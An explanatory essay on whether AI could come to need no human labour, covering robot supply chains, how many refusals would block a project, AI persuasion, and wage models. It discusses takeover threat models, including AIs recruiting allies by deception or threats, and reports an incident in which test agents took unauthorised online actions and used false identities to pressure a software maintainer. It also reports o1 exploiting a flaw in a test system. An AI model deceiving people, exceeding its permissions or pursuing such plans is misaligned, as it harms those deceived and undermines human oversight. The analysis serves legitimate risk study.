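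The part most likely to run short is the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers make about three million of one important type a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so that is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. But making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of a chip plant, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. If output reached 5 million humanoids a year in 2030 and then doubled annually, factories would make another 150 million by the end of 2034.

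Whether anyone would want that many depends on whether robots mainly lack good minds, as Cotra thinks, or good bodies. Denain and Rivière offer her some support, because one company, Physical Intelligence, has done high-precision work with simple grippers. Lee thinks human bodies may have advantages that engineers can't yet copy, such as a cut finger's ability to heal itself. He notes that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra would like to know whether $100 million could buy a really good robot hand. If it could, the obstacle is profitability, and if not, Lee is probably right that the technology doesn't exist yet.

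Frequent breakdowns are a good reason to expect robots to spread slowly through the economy, but a weaker reason to think that an AI acting for itself could not use them. Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed for manufacturing, where costs fall predictably as output grows, but said that a robot whose elbow motor wore out every week would never be profitable. But he also said that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could keep repairing or replacing them.

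Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire someone to do the rest, and then expand by adding more of both. The number of robots could grow this way for decades while people still do the remaining work. This seems likely wherever those workers are cheap and easy to find. Cotra's forecast depends on AI becoming good at learning unfamiliar tasks, because an AI supply chain contains too many odd jobs for companies to automate each one in advance.

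Very capable AI might also skip the robot stage. Cotra can imagine AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until it produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades.

### Moravec's paradox in a growth model

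The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people find easy, such as walking and picking up a cup, can take far more computing than things they find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this idea to an economic model by Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any job given enough computing power.

In Bara's example the economy needs one kind of thinking and one kind of physical work. Let α be the computing needed to replace an hour of human work, L the hours of work available each year, and Q₀ the computing available at the start. Computing grows by about 22 per cent a year, or e^(0.2t) after t years. AI can take over a kind of work completely when the available computing reaches αL, which happens after

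t = ln(αL / Q₀) / 0.2

Bara sets L at 10⁹ hours and Q₀, the starting amount of computation, at 10²² operations a year. Replacing an hour of thinking takes 10¹⁴ operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. Thinking therefore needs 10²³ operations a year, ten times Q₀, and AI takes it over after about 11.5 years. Physical work needs 10³⁰ operations a year, and AI takes it over after about 92 years.

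The gap between these dates follows directly from the assumed costs. L and Q₀ affect both dates equally, so they cancel, leaving

gap = ln(10⁷) / 0.2 ≈ 81 years

Changing the assumptions changes the gap a great deal:

| How many times more computing physical work needs | Gap if computing grows 22% a year | Gap if computing doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million (Bara's figure) | 81 years | 23 years |
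| 100,000 | 58 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 35 years | 10 years |

The dates are even less reliable. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing at 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example uses 10²² operations per year. The first figure is about 32 million times larger, because a year has about 32 million seconds. If it is right and everything else stays the same, AI could take over physical work in about six years and could have taken over mental work about 75 years ago. The second result is absurd, so the example is best read as an illustration of how a difference in cost becomes a delay.

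It also leaves out most of Lee's worries, such as robots wearing out, breaking down and having clumsy hands. Physical work is expensive in the example only because controlling a body takes so much computing. Bara does consider physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate. In the two-task example, workers would then keep half of all income forever. This resembles Lee's chance of "never", but Bara assumes that such tasks exist and does not identify one.

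### Weaker milestones and a later one

Cotra considers full self-sufficiency a late milestone, and she expects weaker ones to matter more for policy. A million people might be enough to sustain an AI population at the first of these, then ten thousand, then one thousand. It also matters whether those people must be specialists or could follow instructions. Luisa Rodriguez, setting out the views of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a possible step on the way to robots in which AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Lee, who imagined a whole society run this way, thinks it would need tens of millions of people.

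These numbers determine how many people would have to refuse before an AI ran short of help. Suppose ten million people could do the work. If the AI needed five million of them, it would run short once just over half refused. If it needed a thousand, more than 9,999,000 would have to refuse. Fewer people would have to refuse if the skills were scarce. If the AI needed a thousand chip engineers and only 1,500 existed, 501 of them could stop it by refusing.

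A government that waited for full self-sufficiency would therefore act long after most people had lost this power. It might also fail to recognise self-sufficiency when it came. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd tasks, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

Her later milestone is supremacy in AI production, when people would only get in the way and removing them would raise output. She thinks AI would then surpass people at practically any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as mining ore, launching a rocket or blowing something up. According to Planned Obsolescence, every country would by then depend entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. An AI that had only just become self-sufficient would be in a much weaker position.

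### Signs to watch

If Cotra is right that AI will automate AI research before it automates factories, the earliest signs will appear in software. She would like AI companies to report the share of their code changes that AI both writes and reviews. She also wants them to report test scores on a fixed schedule, since a company could choose not to release its best systems. Later signs would appear in the physical supply chain.

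**Humanoid output.** Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make about 75 million in 2031. But most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so the number doing useful work would be a better measure. Sales of four-legged robots, which already work in inspection and security, may be a steadier guide. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of these, with output doubling every ten months.

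Lee and Cotra would read some of these figures differently. Lee thinks humanoids are the best early sign. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra would count any robot that took over part of the supply chain, including an arm bolted to a factory floor.

Useful measures of progress toward self-sufficiency are how many hours a robot works before it needs repair and how many of its repairs another robot can do. Lee says he would expect self-sufficiency sooner if cheap, reliable humanoid robots spread quickly, even if their hands were poor.

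**Hand dexterity.** Cotra wants a graph of how robot hands improve from year to year. The interviewee in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* says that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person but are not close to human dexterity. The article also reports that 80 per cent of 3,000 people at a robotics debate thought robots would not replace human workers soon. This is an opinion, and "soon" is undefined, but the people who hold it know the machines. Complex hands could also slow production. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, the motors that move its joints. If other makers followed, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

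**Unattended hours in chip plants.** Cotra wants to know how much physical work people still do at TSMC. A simple test would be how long a plant could keep making good chips with nobody inside. If it could do so for several months, that would mean machines were handling most repairs. A single night shift would prove little, because many faults occur less than once a night.

Cotra most wants someone to track **the number of people AI cannot do without**, and her guess of tens of millions is only a starting point. If the true number were 30 million and it halved every year, it would fall to a thousand in about 15 years, or in about seven and a half if it halved every six months.

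## Could an AI get the human help it still needs without human consent?

An AI that still needed ten million workers would not have to persuade them to share its goals. Most people who work on a large project consent only to do a job for pay, not to what the project makes possible. A quartz miner in Spruce Pine has no say in which chips the quartz goes into, and nobody asks the driver who delivers cement to a data centre what its computers should be used for.

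### Why one worker's refusal changes little

An employer can depend on workers in general without depending on any one of them. Suppose 1,000 people are building a power station, and few of them know that it will serve an AI with dangerous goals. If an electrician finds out and resigns, she loses her wages and the contractor hires another electrician. The project would stop only if too many people left for the contractor to replace, say 300. The electrician might be willing to leave if 299 others left too, but see no point in leaving alone. If everyone reasons as she does, all 1,000 stay, even if they would all like the project to stop.

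Workers therefore need to know what they are contributing to and have some reason to expect that others will refuse with them. A union vote or a public warning can provide that reason. An AI could weaken the restraint by misleading workers about the job's purpose, or by paying them so well that leaving would cost them a lot. It could also threaten them, but that is riskier for the AI because everyone it threatens has a strong reason to look for help.

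### Using the industry that people already have

In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares answer the objection that an AI would need a civilisation of its own before it could be dangerous. They argue that once one AI has an ability, its developers can copy that AI onto as many computers as they have. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025.

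They also argue that an AI wouldn't have to build a supply chain from nothing, because it could run on our computers and take control of machines we had already built. It could then use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed what we had built. They present this as a guess about what an AI could do.

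If this argument is right, an AI's dependence on people would protect us only while it was building a replacement for human industry. But if an AI openly seized a chip plant, the technicians might not come to work, leaving it with excellent equipment and nobody to repair it. The argument therefore needs an explanation of why people would keep working.

### Could AIs of human ability find allies?

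Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, offers such an account in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that AIs can do anything a person can do from a computer, but nothing more. He also assumes that they want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and leaves why they would for another time.

Karnofsky's argument depends on how many copies of the AI could run. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Using Cotra's earlier estimates of how much computing each takes, he calculates that the computers used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money by trading or doing research and spend it on more computers. They could also win human allies through deception, threats or sincere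 promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge, and these allies could rent servers and land for them.

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make this harder, but he expects that the AIs, with so many of them, would find a way around it. He also expects warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He notes that in revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

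A lot depends on the assumption that the AIs coordinate. If even a few copies warned people, the rest would lose much of their advantage. Having several hundred million AIs would also help less with physical work than with computer work. They could write many job advertisements, but they would still need people to do jobs such as pouring concrete.

### Why large projects are hard to hide

A common-sense reply to both arguments is that large physical projects are slow and visible, and need permission from many people. A chip factory takes years to build and uses as much electricity as a town. Its owner needs land, building permits, water, a grid connection and machines from a few specialised suppliers. ASML sells only a few hundred lithography systems a year, so it would notice a large order from a stranger.

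If a project needs 20 separate permissions and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one, its chance of getting all 20 is only about 12 per cent. But retrying helps here as much as it does with experiments, and a refused applicant can often apply somewhere else. With three independent chances at each permission, the chance of getting all 20 rises to 98 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, because officials rely on each other's checks, so one convincing lie might get past several of them, though an alarmed official might also alert the rest.

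A more serious weakness of the reply is that people can see a project without suspecting it. A robot factory looks the same whoever will eventually benefit from it, and companies already want to build robot factories for profit. For this reason, Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful. The reply is therefore strong only against an AI that needs something no company would want. Otherwise, the AI can wait for companies to build what it needs, though slow construction still gives people several years to change their minds.

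### How much work have AI agents paid for?

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hire people for jobs the agents cannot do. Semafor reported that the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. It also reported that an agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

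Much less work seems to be done through the site than these numbers suggest. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on 20 February and found 303. Together these offered 12,049 places for workers, exactly the number of "bounties" the site claimed on its homepage, so Semafor's figure may also count places. Ninety-nine listings came through channels meant for software, although a person could have been directing the software.

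Requesters had filled very few of the places. Mehta and Deshkumar give the share as 0.8 per cent in one part of their paper, but in another they report 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 per cent. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker. One of the two researchers did a small task for a listing and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

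The site was larger by the end of May but not clearly busier. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 980 listings there and one on a rival site. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the 981. Of the 779 that actually offered a task, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and these were posted under only 20 names. The labels are poor evidence of whether a person or software posted a listing, since Mehta and Deshkumar had found that almost every listing posted by software was labelled "human". Neither study could measure how much work people finished.

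A shortage of paid work held the market back, since there were plenty of willing workers. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. Workers could see what a task involved but not what it was for, and often could not tell whether a person or a program had set it. Some also applied for work that looked dishonest, such as taking job interviews in another person's name. Signing up was free, so the registrations are weak evidence about who would accept a real job, but they do suggest that many people would not turn work down just because an AI was offering it.

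The clearest case of an AI hiring people for lasting work comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. For its shop in San Francisco, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders the shop did not need. According to AI Directory, the company said Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI.

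The two workers do real work for wages, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). People also supplied the money and the lease. When about 25 journalists gave another of the company's agents their orders at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it had not made. An agent with these weaknesses could not manage thousands of builders. But Luna seems to have had little trouble finding strangers and getting them to say yes, which is the part of the job that most concerns consent.

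### Can AI persuade people better than experts can?

An AI that could not pay people might try to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group of persuaders shifted agreement, relative to the comparison group.

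| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment used real money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

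The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, but the claims' accuracy made little difference, and people were poor at noticing false ones.

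Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

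This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people better than experts can in a short written conversation, but much weaker evidence that it could recruit a workforce. Giving away 21 pence of a bonus is very different from taking a job or breaking a law, and a project that lasts years needs people who stay persuaded. An AI could keep talking to its recruits, but nobody has tested whether that would keep them persuaded.

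However, an AI recruiting helpers would not have to persuade the average person. If one person in 1,000 agreed to help, five million conversations would produce 5,000 helpers. But the other 4,995,000 people would have heard the request too, and any of them could report it. The AI could avoid this by asking only for things that sounded harmless, but then it would hardly need to be exceptionally persuasive.

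### The maintainer who refused

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive real people. The test measured hacking skills, and AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them.

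In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It used false identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in some runs without this fault too. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Willison. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests, so much of what the public knows comes from AISI's own account.

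The refusal shows that one person can block a plan. Unlike the electrician at the power station, the maintainer could examine the code that would do the harm and had the authority to reject it. Software maintainers also expect strangers to send them bad code. An official approving a warehouse lease has less reason to be suspicious, and checking an ordinary lease may reveal nothing wrong.

A single refusal also doesn't show how often other people would refuse. If nine maintainers in ten would say no, an agent that could approach ten of them would still have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one yes. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The refusal didn't stop the agent, which considered trying again. AISI's security team stopped it when they noticed unusual network traffic and ended all the runs within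 an hour. The agent needed AISI's permission to keep running, as well as the maintainer's permission for one step of its plan.

### How many refusals would stop a large project?

For any one kind of worker, the number of refusals needed to stop a project is the number of people who could do the job, minus the number the project needs, plus one. A project that needs several kinds of worker stops as soon as it runs short of any one kind. The table applies this to an invented project that depends on 5,000 people.

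| Role | People needed | People who could do it | Refusals that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders and factory workers | 4,000 | 400,000 | 396,001 |
| Specialist technicians | 990 | 3,000 | 2,011 |
| Officials and suppliers whose approval nobody else can give | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The builders could hardly stop this project by refusing, even though they make up most of its workforce. The technicians could stop it if about two-thirds of their profession refused, which would probably require a union or a professional body. Any one of the ten approvers could stop it alone. In a real project, the approvers might include the grid operator, the only maker of an essential machine, or the company whose computers the AI runs on.

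The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI that needed ten particular people would know whom to pay, deceive or threaten. Their employers could also replace anyone who refused, as armies can replace soldiers who refuse orders. One person's refusal would block the AI only if the next person in the job refused too, which usually requires a law, a professional rule or colleagues who support the refusal.

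Workers who cannot stop a project themselves can still warn someone who can. If each of the 5,000 had an independent one in 1,000 chance of discovering the project's purpose and reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 per cent. If each had a one in 100,000 chance, it would be about 5 per cent. A builder's warning could therefore achieve far more than a resignation, provided there was something to discover and the warning reached an approver willing to act on it.

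## Would an AI that needs nobody still gain by trading with people?

An AI that could replace all of these workers might still find some of them worth hiring, much as a manager pays someone to do a job the manager could do better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention J. Storrs Hall's 2007 suggestion that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to profit from trade. His suggestion relies on comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817.

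### Why the better producer still gains

A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does. Suppose an AI can make 100 machine parts or do 50 repairs in a day, while a person can make 2 parts or do 4 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two parts for each repair, while the person gives up only half a part. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs.

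The table shows what happens if they trade at a price of one part per repair.

| | Could make in a day | Has without trade | Has with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 parts or 50 repairs | 60 parts, 20 repairs | 62 parts, 20 repairs |
| Person | 2 parts or 4 repairs | 1 part, 2 repairs | 2 parts, 2 repairs |

The person spends the whole day on repairs, keeps two and sells the other two to the AI for two parts. The AI does two fewer repairs, makes four more parts in the time it saves, and gives the person two of them. Any price between half a part and two parts per repair would leave both better off.

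Trade doubles the person's parts but gives the AI only about 3 per cent more parts, because one person adds little to what the AI makes. If the AI made a thousand times as much, the same trade would add about 0.003 per cent.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with working alone, and an AI might have other options. The theorem also leaves out the effort that trading takes. In the example, the AI gains two parts a day, which it could make itself in about half an hour. If explaining the repairs and checking them took longer than that each day, the AI would do better to work alone. If it became ten times faster at everything, it could spend only about three minutes a day on explaining and checking before trade stopped being worthwhile.

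The theorem also assumes that neither side can take what the other owns. An AI that could seize the person's workshop would compare the 62 parts it gets from trade to what it could make with the workshop. The theorem assumes, too, that neither side can replace the other. If the food and energy that keep the person alive could instead run a machine that did ten repairs a day, the AI might prefer the machine.

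In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky objects that Ricardo's arithmetic takes the continued existence of everyone's labour as given. He points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, they could have traded peacefully with the people living there, but the Europeans did not necessarily value those people's labour more than the land.

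### Why engines replaced horses

Comparative advantage gives everyone something to sell, but the price may not cover their upkeep, meaning the land, energy and materials needed to keep a person or a machine working. If one repair trades for one part, the person in the table has goods worth three parts a day without trade and four with it. If food and shelter cost five parts a day, trade makes the person better off but still leaves them one part a day short of what they need to live.

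Horses were in this position after the car and the tractor arrived. They still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) explains that horses needed stables on city land and people to look after them, and owners could make more money by using that land and labour for something else. He says feed was not the main problem, since calories were getting cheaper.

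Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, note that total spending on horses has risen and fallen since machines took over most of the work horses did, but has not approached zero. This is some comfort to anyone who fears that demand for human work will vanish. But spending can hold up while the number of horses collapses, if owners spend far more on each one. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people now keep far fewer horses, largely for entertainment.

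Unlike horses, people can vote, go to court and buy land while its price is low. These advantages protect people from an AI only if it respects their property or they can make it do so.

### The land that feeds one person

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and 8.2 billion people, or roughly 0.2 hectares per person, a little over a quarter of a football pitch. This average includes land used to grow animal feed and fuel, so someone living on plants could manage with less.

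A large solar farm in a sunny place generates around 1,000 megawatt-hours per hectare each year. The 0.2 hectares that feed one person would therefore supply 200 megawatt-hours a year, or a steady 23 kilowatts if batteries stored power for the night. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and cooling might add another two. So the same land could run almost two AI servers, or perhaps one in cloudy northern Europe.

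Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so two servers perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, while Trammell and Korinek use a figure of 10¹⁵. The servers therefore match about 16 brains on the lowest figure and about a sixtieth of a brain on the highest. These comparisons assume that the software uses computing as efficiently as a brain does, which may not be true of AI systems.

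Earnings are a more revealing comparison. World output is about $14,000 a year per person. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a typical price in 2025, the 16 chips bring in about $280,000 a year. Replacing the servers every five or six years would cost perhaps $600,000, which leaves well over $150,000 a year before other costs.

But most of that money pays for the chips. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the plot's electricity is worth only $10,000 a year before the cost of panels, which is less than the person produces. Today an AI company would gain much more from another chip than from another field. If chips became so cheap that electricity was the scarce item, companies would bid up the price of land, and the person might no longer be able to afford the plot.

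### The case for well-paid human work

Smith's optimism rests on that scarcity of chips. He grants that AI may become better than people at every task, and considers what else the same computing power could do. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can provide either a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the person can earn elsewhere, which Smith takes to be much less than $200.

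A reader objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that abundant AI would make society richer, and that richer people would want more of what AI does best. Diverting AI to lesser jobs would therefore mean giving up more and more value. If average income reached $10 million, he wrote, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

Trammell and Korinek offer another reason for hope by comparing robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the existing workers gain as a group, though some may lose. This holds as long as labour and capital are the only things that limit production.

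People may also prefer some services because a person provides them. Korinek expects continuing demand for human childcare, sport, art and religious services. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that any amount of computing could replace athletes, because spectators pay partly to see human struggle. This is good evidence that people will go on hiring each other, but much weaker evidence that an AI would hire them, since an AI whose only goal was to compute digits of pi would not pay extra for a human singer.

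Smith's argument depends on computing being scarce for reasons that do not also make food scarce. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that the danger is AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he called for legal limits on what data centres may use. He thinks most governments would act before people starved. He also assumed that people own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries about an AI that successfully demands its own means of production. A self-sufficient AI beyond human control would remove the protection that both government limits and human ownership provide. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to his original essay, argues that comparative advantage rests on simplifying assumptions that do not hold in conditions so far from ordinary.

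### Restrepo's limit on wages

Restrepo agrees with Smith that human work would keep some value, but derives a ceiling for it. In the model that Bara later adapted, if people put in L hours of a task and computers devote Q units of computing to it, the amount done is

L + Q/α

where α, as before, is the computing needed to replace an hour of human work. Suppose α is 500 units and each extra unit of computing adds 4 cents to output. An hour of work then saves $20 worth of computing. No employer would pay more than $20 for it, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling much below that.

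As computers multiply, the value of one more unit of computing settles at a constant level in Restrepo's model, instead of rising as Smith expects. The worker still earns $20 an hour when the economy is a thousand times larger. If C is the computing needed to replace everybody's work and Q is now all the computing in the economy, labour's share of income can be no higher than

C / (Q + C)

The ceiling is a half when Q equals C, and 1 per cent when Q is 99 times C. Eventually it approaches zero.

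Some work may never be worth automating. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work (such as producing energy), which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work (such as hospitality), which does not. Computers eventually take over all bottleneck work, though people may still work beside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, but it pays less than the computing to replace them would cost, because employers would automate it if it paid more.

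Restrepo argues that a very large trading partner makes both goods and sets the price, so comparative advantage need not make people and AI specialise in different work. In the table of parts and repairs, many competing AIs would bid the price of a repair up to two parts, because an AI gives up making two parts when it does a repair itself. The person would then receive the whole gain from the trade.

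In Restrepo's long-run economy, wages equal everything that workers add to output. This is good for workers' wages but bad for their security, because if they all disappeared, output would fall by the amount of their wages and the owners of the computers would earn exactly what they earned before. A single AI with no rival employers could pay workers less than they add and keep some of the difference, but that difference would be a shrinking share of its income.

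Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. They could set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least as much to work elsewhere. The argument is sound if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He concedes that it fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy, though he expects AI to increase the supply of both. Thompson and colleagues are less confident that workers would gain. They note that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, unlike today's, and that scarce materials could still limit growth.

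### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett makes land and energy central in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He writes total output as

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, and c is also land's share of income. AI workers count as labour because they can do everything people do. If labour and capital both grow n times while technology and land stay the same, wages change by a factor of n⁻ᶜ. The table shows wages as a percentage of their starting level.

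| Land's share of income | After labour and capital grow 1,000-fold | After they grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% | 13% | 1.6% |

Trammell and Korinek put the present share of all natural resources below 5 per cent. At that level, technology would have to improve by only about 41 per cent to cancel the effect of 1,000-fold growth. Barnett accepts that faster innovation could keep wages up for many years, but argues that it cannot do so forever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

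Land's share of income could also rise. Trammell and Korinek point out that if other inputs are poor substitutes for a fixed resource, its owners eventually receive nearly all income. They do not expect a hard limit soon, because sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. Starting from today's energy use, a robot economy that doubled its use every 1.2 years, the pace Binder calculated for output, would match that supply in about 15 years.

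In earlier centuries, wages could not stay below what a worker needed to survive, because hunger reduced the number of workers until pay recovered. Barnett thinks AI would remove this floor. Employers could keep adding AI workers until pay fell to the cost of running one, which might be far less than the cost of feeding a person. He puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but these are personal guesses that he did not derive from the formula.

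The answer depends largely on how well AI can substitute for people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms raise their use of machines per worker when workers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, where land receives 5 per cent of income and technology improves only the machines, wages keep rising if this figure is below 20, so machines can be very good substitutes without driving wages down. Barnett's result holds only if machines are nearly perfect substitutes, and self-sufficiency would tend to imply that they are for any work an AI wanted done.

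The three economists differ mainly over what is scarce:

| | What limits production | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Computing, which people can do without | They could keep rising |
| Restrepo | Computing and human skill | They settle at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker |
| Barnett | In the long run, land and energy, which people and AI both need | They eventually fall towards the cost of running an AI worker |

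All three mostly assume that people keep what they own. If they do, low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because they will also have income from investments. Restrepo similarly notes that people own land as well as their own labour. These replies are reasonable for an economy that people still govern. But Barnett warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and his analysis implies that they could not then rely on wages to live.

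### Would a superintelligence spare Earth its sunlight?

Even if people could not pay for the land they live on, a superintelligence might not need it. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Yudkowsky responds to claims of this kind in his MIRI essay.

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy if it left a gap to keep Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares this with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77. Arnault would hardly miss the money, but he won't send it to a stranger unless he wants to.

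To buy the sunlight instead, people would have to turn it into something that the AI valued more than whatever it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky likens this to selling Arnault a single biscuit for $77, which would work only if he could not get one more cheaply elsewhere. Earth receives about 21 megawatts of sunlight for each person alive, while a human body runs on about 100 watts, so people would have to be extraordinarily productive to offer enough in exchange.

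The comparison counts against the claim that Earth must be safe because space is so big. Even if an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, that is a reason to spare it only if the AI wants what doing so would achieve. The comparison does not rule out an AI that cares slightly about people, or one that finds taking the light more trouble than it is worth.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He argues that companies train AI to solve harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence. He cites a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. This is evidence of persistence, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, because o1's task had a definite end.

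His argument from competition is better. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. Many modest AIs would not protect Earth if one of their successors was ambitious and strong enough to take Earth's sunlight.

### An agent indifferent to where people live

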